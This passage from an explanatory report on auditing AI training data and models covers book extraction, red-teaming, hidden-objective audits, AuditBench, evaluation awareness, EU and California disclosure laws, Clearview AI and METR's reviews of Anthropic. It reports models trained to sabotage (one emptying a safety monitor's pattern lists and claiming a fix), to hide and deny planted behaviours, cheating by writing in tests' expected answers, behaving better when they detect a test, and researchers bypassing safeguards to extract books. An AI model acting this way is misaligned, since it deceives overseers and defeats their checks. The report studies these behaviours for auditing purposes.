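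In the test of one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. In the tests of facts, at most 35% stated the fact, and many of the others were only related to it. With the Wikipedia-trained model and one of the methods, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result, in which the gap narrowed as models grew.

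Newer methods are faster, but researchers have mostly tested them on small models. *STRIDE* (2026) compared estimates with the results of training models on 256 subsets of the data. For a model with 1.38 billion weights, it reports correlations of only 0.07 and 0.11 for two established methods, where 1 would be perfect. Two others were too slow to finish. The paper's new method did better and ran more than ten times faster than the best earlier one, but the leading commercial models are far larger than any in the test.

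### Recovering text from a model

Tracing requires access to the training data. If a developer keeps the data secret, outsiders can still try to extract text that the model has memorised. Recent studies have recovered whole books this way. Memorised text can also appear by accident, as when Whisper transcribes silence as a dated ZDF subtitling credit.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues took overlapping 100-token passages from each book. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They could do this without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. To reach 50%, a model must give the right token a probability of about 98.6% at each step, on average, which is very unlikely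 unless it has memorised the passage.

By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for a similar-sized Llama model from 2023. The team later got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the entire book from the first few words of the opening chapter. But the models had not memorised most of the books in the study, so the result for one famous book is weak evidence about the rest.

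Many commercial services hide these probabilities, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used ordinary requests instead. They asked each model to continue the opening of a book and, if it complied, kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact stretches of the output. For the first Harry Potter book, the results were:

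| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its 4.0% may mostly reflect its safeguards. Developers have since replaced all four models, and the results do not show how much of a book their successors would reproduce.

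Extraction of this length is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but it does not show where the developer got the text, since a popular novel exists in many copies online, including illegal ones. The tester also needs the original book for comparison, so the method works best for confirming a suspicion. It cannot list what else the data contains, and a failed attempt does not show that a text was absent.

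### Content, behaviour and documentation

An inspector with complete access to the data still could not predict a model's behaviour. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported a set of facts from Wikipedia, the model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so it could apparently answer many of the questions from other clues. Harmless-looking data can also have unexpected effects. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers, and it learned to answer in German. An inspector can justify removing an illegal image or a private record without knowing its effect on the model, but claiming that a removal made the model safer requires testing the model.

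Outsiders who cannot see the training data depend on what its developers write about it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues (2021) proposed that dataset makers answer a standard set of questions, including why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it should not be used for. LAION-5B came with answers to such questions. The answers could describe the filters LAION had used, but not the illegal links the filters had missed, because LAION did not know about them.

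Many dataset makers leave such forms incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on risks and limitations had the smallest share of the text. Completed forms can also contain errors. In an earlier audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, the Data Provenance Initiative found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and that more than half of the licences they listed were incorrect.

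The initiative could find these errors because it could trace the datasets to their original sources. If a developer publishes only a description of its training data, even one required by law, outsiders can't check the description against the data.

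## What can an inspection of the model find?

An outsider who cannot see a model's training data can still inspect the model. Inspections have uncovered faults that researchers planted in language models and trained the models to hide. But an inspection that finds no faults only sets an upper limit on how often the model fails under the test conditions, and some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

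### What a clean record is worth

The simplest inspection is to give the model tasks and count its failures. Suppose it completes n randomly chosen tasks without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 1,000 clean tests the limit is 0.3%, so the model could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

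The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the model always fails on the same questions, asking 100 questions ten times each counts as only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

The tests must also resemble real use. A perfect score on clips of clear speech is almost no evidence of what Whisper will write during a silence. Even a representative sample can miss a rare condition. If a model misbehaves only with one kind of user, who accounts for 1 in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Backdoors are the extreme case because ordinary requests do not contain the trigger.

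### Searching for failures

Testers can instead look for inputs that make the model fail, which is called red-teaming. An experiment at Anthropic shows that this finds rare faults much faster than random testing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data. Two of the versions committed flagrant sabotage in less than 1% of tests based on outside users' coding sessions. A fault with a rate of 0.5% has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 100 random tests.

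The team mixed these saboteurs with two harmless models and audited all five. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, which random labelling would do one time in 32. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, then reported that the problem was fixed.

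On its own, the agent caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always mentioned the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The harmless models in the experiment were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors.

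Red-teaming does not show how often a fault occurs in use. If a search produced 50 failures in 2,100 conversations, milder instructions would lower that 2.4% rate even if the model stayed the same. Treutlein and colleagues therefore use such scores only to compare models that went through the same search. The 3/n limit does not apply to a search that finds no failures, because its conversations are not a random sample of real use.

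### What access to the inside adds

In black-box testing, the inspector sees only a model's outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, and usually the ability to train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a third kind, "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

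White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An inspector who has the weights can find out in one calculation how a small change to each number would affect the model's answer, and then change them all in the most damaging direction. An inspector who could only submit pictures and change one number at a time would need about 150,000 queries to get the same information. Better black-box methods exist, but many of them still estimate indirectly what an inspector could calculate directly from the weights. The advantage is smaller for language models, because an inspector cannot change a word by a tiny amount.

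An inspector can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether abilities its developer tried to remove come back. Safety training often suppresses an ability without erasing it, so a model that refuses every dangerous request in conversation may comply after a little fine-tuning. This matters most for models whose weights the public can download.

Inspecting a model can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Conversations can reveal this behavior, but no number of them can rule it out. It would be better evidence if a classifier could not tell from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, though not proof, because a more powerful classifier might succeed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is unsettled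 even for small systems. For example, the successful repairs to Whisper pointed to different parts of the network.

### A hidden objective

Researchers can test how well an inspection works by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective and to conceal this, then gave it to four teams of auditors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams found the objective. They contrast this with another exercise, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

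Four teams are too few for a reliable comparison of methods, and a team that knows the answer cannot play again. Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator that could repeat the game many times. It could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

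Pooling helps because investigators explore different ideas, but someone still has to recognise the right one. If ten investigators worked independently, at least one would find the objective about 75% of the time. The others might report something else that sounded just as plausible.

Anthropic found that success depended heavily on interpretability tools and a search of the training data, neither of which is available to an ordinary user. The search finds passages by meaning, so an investigator with only a vague suspicion can look for material that might have taught the model the behaviour. In one investigation, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed.

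Training data would probably be less useful for finding most natural faults. The planted objective came from material that researchers had added to create it, whereas a natural fault may come from patterns scattered across billions of web pages. The 42% figure may also overstate how well the investigator performs, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test it.

Anthropic's two other agents had narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read many suspicious conversations.

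### Fifty-six models with known faults

Researchers can learn little about other faults from a single planted one, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 artificial documents describing a fictional model that behaved that way in tests.

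Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. Before this step, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. Asking a model about its faults is therefore a poor test if training has rewarded it for denying them.

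An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
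| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box ones, although none of them are available in an ordinary chat window. They seem to work partly by making a model reproduce something like its training data. For example, some models had learned from example conversations to praise Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had one of these models write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 runs. The investigator rarely found it using chat alone.

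Tools that read or changed internal activity had mixed results. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. No tool helped much on the hardest group, the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, where the best one improved on ordinary chat by only 2.1 points.

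### A good tool in clumsy hands

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by asking an AI judge whether the tool's output revealed the planted behaviour. Many tools that did well in this test did not help the investigator.

The investigator often left a tool unused. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did so. Adding a helper model that wrote varied prompts and ran them all largely fixed this, which is why the tool worked so much better with a helper.

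Other tools produced false leads. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these confessions. The investigator also relied too heavily on the red-teaming agent's reports. It correctly identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 when it had the reports.

Even good evidence did not always lead the investigator to the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the tests' expected answers. An interpretability tool pointed to features connected with competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, reports described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

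A more capable investigator would probably use the tools better. But all 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was allowed ten guesses, so the success rates do not measure how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that had none. The sabotage experiment is more informative about such false alarms because two of its five models were harmless.

### Do auditors need white-box access?

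Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is too limited for serious audits. Inspectors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and they cannot separate the model from filters the developer has placed around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without removing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit state what access the auditors had, and that auditors get more access when an audit requires more scrutiny.

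*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box testing. These tests work on any kind of model, examine the system as it would behave in practice, and carry fewer of the risks of greater access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when auditors need more.

AuditBench gives this position some support, since its best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. However, none of the tools in the comparison searched the training data or trained the model further, and much of the argument for greater access depends on those two methods. The result is also a weak reason to deny access permanently, because it covers only today's interpretability tools and researchers need access to develop better ones.

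Developers' main objection is that auditors could leak the weights or other trade secrets, and leaked weights could help people misuse a model. Casper and colleagues suggest several safeguards. An auditor can send programs to run on the developer's servers and receive only the results, perhaps after testing them on a mock version of the model. Auditors who need unrestricted access can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They can also sign confidentiality agreements and accept rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

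These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. An auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights from some internal data, so the interface has to restrict requests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that building an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem. They also say it is unclear whether developers could give outside auditors the same incentives to keep secrets as employees have. But employees already know the secrets, and competitors regularly try to hire them, so auditors may not be the greater risk.

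Inspecting a model on site is expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that other industries accept this cost, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. The comparison is persuasive for the few companies that train the most capable models. It is much less persuasive for a small team that has adapted Whisper to a new language. Such a team could make site visits unnecessary by publishing its weights and data.

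### When the model recognises the test

Inspectors usually assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In November 2026, the LessWrong user peralice tested this assumption on two recent Claude models, using a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). One version of the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without this sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

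The experiment was small and covered one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The sentence may also have worked as a hint that good behaviour mattered, which would not require the model to behave well in tests generally. The same investigation found that Fable 5.2's descriptions of some of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code, so correct reports of cheating at first looked like grader errors.

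Experiments that change a model's reasoning provide firmer evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the organisation FAR.AI, a researcher describes removing passages in which a model had reasoned that it was being tested. Covert misbehaviour then increased, which suggests that the model's belief that it was being tested had been limiting such behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six open models could partly distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. Its AUC was above 0.7 for each model, where guessing scores 0.5. Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, however. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' stated suspicions had little effect on what they did. It also cites an earlier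 study by Sheshadri and others, in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they believed they were observed.

These results may differ because they come from different models. Anthropic's recent models recognise tests more often, and its own measurements suggest that this affects their choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange (Fortune, 2025). For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used interpretability tools to look for unspoken suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit conversations these readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

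The figure does not show how awareness of being tested affected the model's choices. A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, which would make the model look safer than it is. It might also treat an obviously fictional scenario as a game and behave worse, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how common awareness is without estimating the direction or size of its effect.

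The first case weakens the 3/n limit. If a model never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of the tests, only the remaining tests count:

highest plausible failure rate in use ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − a)]

If a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 43% of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. The limit rises to 3% if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and there is no limit if it recognises all of them. Testers rarely know what share the model recognises. The share is probably highest for the most extreme scenarios, which look least like ordinary work and are also the hardest to replace with observations of real use.

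Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model had often recognised the tests, so its behaviour could not be trusted to be representative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

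More realistic scenarios would help, but a capable model may learn to recognise those as well. Inspectors can also run the same scenario with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and publish the difference. A small difference would be reassuring only if the model did not suspect a test in either version, so inspectors need a way to measure suspicion. Unspoken suspicion can be detected only by examining the model's internals, which is a practical argument for white-box access.

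### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults could help to estimate what an audit has missed. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, then

natural faults missed ≈ natural faults found × (planted faults missed ÷ planted faults found)

If an agent finds seven of ten planted faults, as Anthropic's did, and also finds 14 natural ones, we can estimate that it missed six natural faults (14 × 3 ÷ 7).

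The assumption that planted faults are as hard to find as those that develop during ordinary training is doubtful. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal activity in ways that researchers can often read. A fault from ordinary training may be spread more widely. Auditors in these games also know that there is probably something to find, and the organisers can describe the planted behaviour in a sentence. CLIP's weaknesses on rare concepts and unusual styles would be harder to describe as a single hidden behaviour.

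In another respect, planted faults are harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to deny their behaviour, while nothing in Whisper's training taught it to hide its invented sentences, and users found them by reading transcripts. Natural faults may be more like planted ones when training rewards concealment, as it did when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat.

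An audit method that misses planted faults is inadequate for faults of that kind, but finding them doesn't show that it would find others. Automated auditors have also found tendencies that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several in the company's Claude 4 models, including one that the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. There was no complete list of those models' faults, so nobody can calculate what share the agent found.

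## Who can require an inspection, and what have they obtained?

Few people outside an AI company can require it to open its training data or models to inspection. The European Commission can demand documents and access to some models, and US regulators can demand documents and testimony when they investigate a company. Laws in the EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Companies agreed voluntarily to the deepest known inspections of leading models, and they have kept some control over what the public can read.

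### The EU's training-data summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. Developers must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline".

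Developers describe the model and the kinds of data they used. They give the amount of data only in broad ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They then list the sources, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and AI-generated data. For scraped data, they name the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though small companies name fewer. Finally, they explain how they respected site owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

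If a developer had scraped every domain in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, its list of scraped domains would contain about 3.3 million names. A newspaper could probably learn from the list that the developer had scraped its site, but not which articles the developer had used.

The duty to publish a summary does not cover most specialised models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose, so the developer of a model like Whisper would probably be exempt.

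The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act lets the Commission's AI Office enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but did not propose changing these dates.

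Few developers published a summary early. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a search in January 2026 that found four, along with a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points, such as whether it named a contact and whether a reader could act on the information:

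| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the legally required summary. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

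The grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, and a developer can get a good grade while disclosing little. The template requires little information about licensed data, the only kind Bria used to train its image generator. The developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 had already published far more about their training data than the law requires, so their summaries added little for an auditor. If a developer keeps its data secret, the summary could be the main public source on that data, but outsiders could not check it.

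The Commission has stronger powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, it can demand documentation from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documentation is insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This is much closer to an audit than the summary is, but the Act's confidentiality rules limit what the Commission can publish.

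### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers to post high-level summaries of the datasets behind any generative AI system made available since January 2022. The summaries must cover 12 categories of information, including the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted material, personal information or AI-generated content. The law is unlikely to apply to CLIP or Clearview AI's face recognition because they do not generate content.

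*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies working to comply. The law has no penalty provision of its own. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls it "modest on its face" and notes that California had not enforced it as of January 2026.

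xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish statements.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he wrote that xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it hard to find that the company was likely to win. The ruling therefore still allows a better-supported claim that a particular disclosure would reveal a secret.

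xAI appealed. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes the company's description of the decision as "flawed from top to bottom". Outside groups filed briefs in July, and CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

xAI's argument is stronger for some facts than for others. Anyone can read a public web page, so naming its site reveals little that competitors could not guess. Choosing which pages to keep and how often to repeat them takes expensive experiments. A competitor would learn much more from those choices than from a list of sources, and AB 2013 asks only for a general description of how the developer cleaned or modified the data.

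### What an auditor would still need

Neither law gives the public access to a dataset or a model. This table compares the required disclosures with what an auditor would need to answer some of the questions that arise with web-trained models:

| Question | EU summary | California summary | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use a certain page? | Names of the largest scraped domains | Sources or owners of datasets | A searchable copy of the data |
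| Did test questions leak into the data? | Names of large public datasets | Sources or owners of datasets | The text, including reworded and translated questions |
| What did the filters miss? | Description of measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | The filters and a sample of what they kept |
| Does the model fail on rare cases? | Nothing | Nothing | The model, and test cases chosen by the auditor |

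Even an honest summary can be wrong. For example, the developers of Soofi S believed their leaked GPQA questions were practice questions, and would have listed them that way.

The summaries can still help an auditor decide where to look. If a developer names a dataset that others have already inspected, such as LAION-5B, the auditor can ask which version the developer used and whether it later removed the known illegal images.

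### Clearview AI under orders

Clearview AI, a US company, sells face recognition to police. It has collected tens of billions of photographs from websites and social media. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, much as CLIP does with whole images. When an officer submits a picture, the software finds the faces with the most similar numbers and shows the officer where the matching photographs came from.

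Clearview had sold this service for several years before 2021, when it entered the face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards agency. Participation is voluntary. That November, The New York Times reported that Clearview was among the ten most accurate of nearly 100 vendors at finding a face among photographs of millions of people. It did less well in a test that simulated controlling access to a building.

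NIST tested Clearview's software on its own collection of photographs, which is much smaller than Clearview's. A larger collection contains more lookalikes. For a person who is not in it, the expected number of false matches is

false matches ≈ N × f

where N is the number of photographs and f is the chance that the software wrongly matches any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that f is one in a billion. A search of 10 million photographs would then produce a false match about once in 100 searches, while a search of 30 billion would produce about 30 false matches each time. An operator can make the matching rule stricter, but the software will then miss more correct matches, especially if the police picture is a blurred still from a security camera.

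In one known error, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid in November 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Louisiana detectives had relied on a Clearview match. Their warrant application mentioned only a "credible source", so the judge who approved it could not tell that the identification came from software. Reid spent six days in jail. Nobody knows how often such errors happen, because US police have no general duty to record or report false matches.

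European regulators dealt mainly with the collection of the photographs. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four also ordered it to stop processing their residents' data, and several ordered it to delete the data it held. France had given Clearview two months to comply in 2021 and received no reply. In 2023 it added a €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's managers, saying the company had ignored the EU authorities.

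Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* adds that the regulator also ordered the company to delete UK residents' data. Clearview contested the decision, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023. The ICO (2025) reports that it won its appeal in October 2025, but that Clearview received permission in December to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

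The October ruling mostly concerned whether UK law applied to Clearview. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) explains that the judges did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the lower tribunal. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reports that the regulator won three of its four grounds of appeal. More than three years after the order, a British resident still could not rely on it to have a photograph deleted.

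American plaintiffs have had more success. In a 2022 settlement under an Illinois privacy law, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the US. The company does its business there, so a US court can enforce the agreement.

A regulator would need to search Clearview's database to confirm that the company had obeyed a European order. Deleting photographs would not change any recognition model already trained on them. None of these orders required Clearview to measure how often searches of its full database give police the wrong person. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, but enforcing the ban against a company outside the EU involves the same difficulties.

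### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices and compel them to produce documents and testimony. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began such an investigation of both companies in the summer of 2026. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

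The FTC used this power in an earlier case against IntelliVision, another face recognition company. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of falsely claiming that it had trained its software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC also required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models developed with its users' pictures.

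The FTC, however, usually asks whether a company misled or harmed consumers. A company that makes no claims about how its model handles rare cases gives the FTC less to investigate, even if the model handles them badly. The agency also normally keeps the documents it collects confidential, so outside researchers cannot use them. By early December 2026, it had not announced any findings from the new investigation.

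### Inspection by agreement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports about its own risks. These reviews are among the most detailed outside inspections of a leading AI company, but METR has no legal power to demand them.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

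This makes the agreement less reassuring for later models. If the main protection is a model's limited ability, that protection weakens as models become more capable, and the reviewers were not confident that the report's methods would detect the higher risk.

Anthropic largely determined the scope of METR's review. It had chosen the argument and evidence in its report, and METR reviewed one section. The reviewers saw the internal version but no other internal material, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes in response to its comments.

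METR had been critical before. In March 2026 it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found parts of Anthropic's argument weak. Some of METR's confidence came from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that no inspection before release can provide. In May, METR reviewed a different section, on automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

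In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as "employee-like", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in its offices. With more access, however, METR also saw more that it could not publish:

| METR's review | What METR saw | What Anthropic withheld from the public |
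|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Some passages of Anthropic's report |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of one report | Parts of Anthropic's report, but nothing from METR's review |
| Speed of AI research, November 2026 | Internal report and extensive other data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

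The November assessment concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot judge it themselves, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

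Deeper access did produce a disagreement on a specific point. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not show that the review caused the announcement, but readers could compare the company's position with an outside assessment.

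### Proposals for independent auditors

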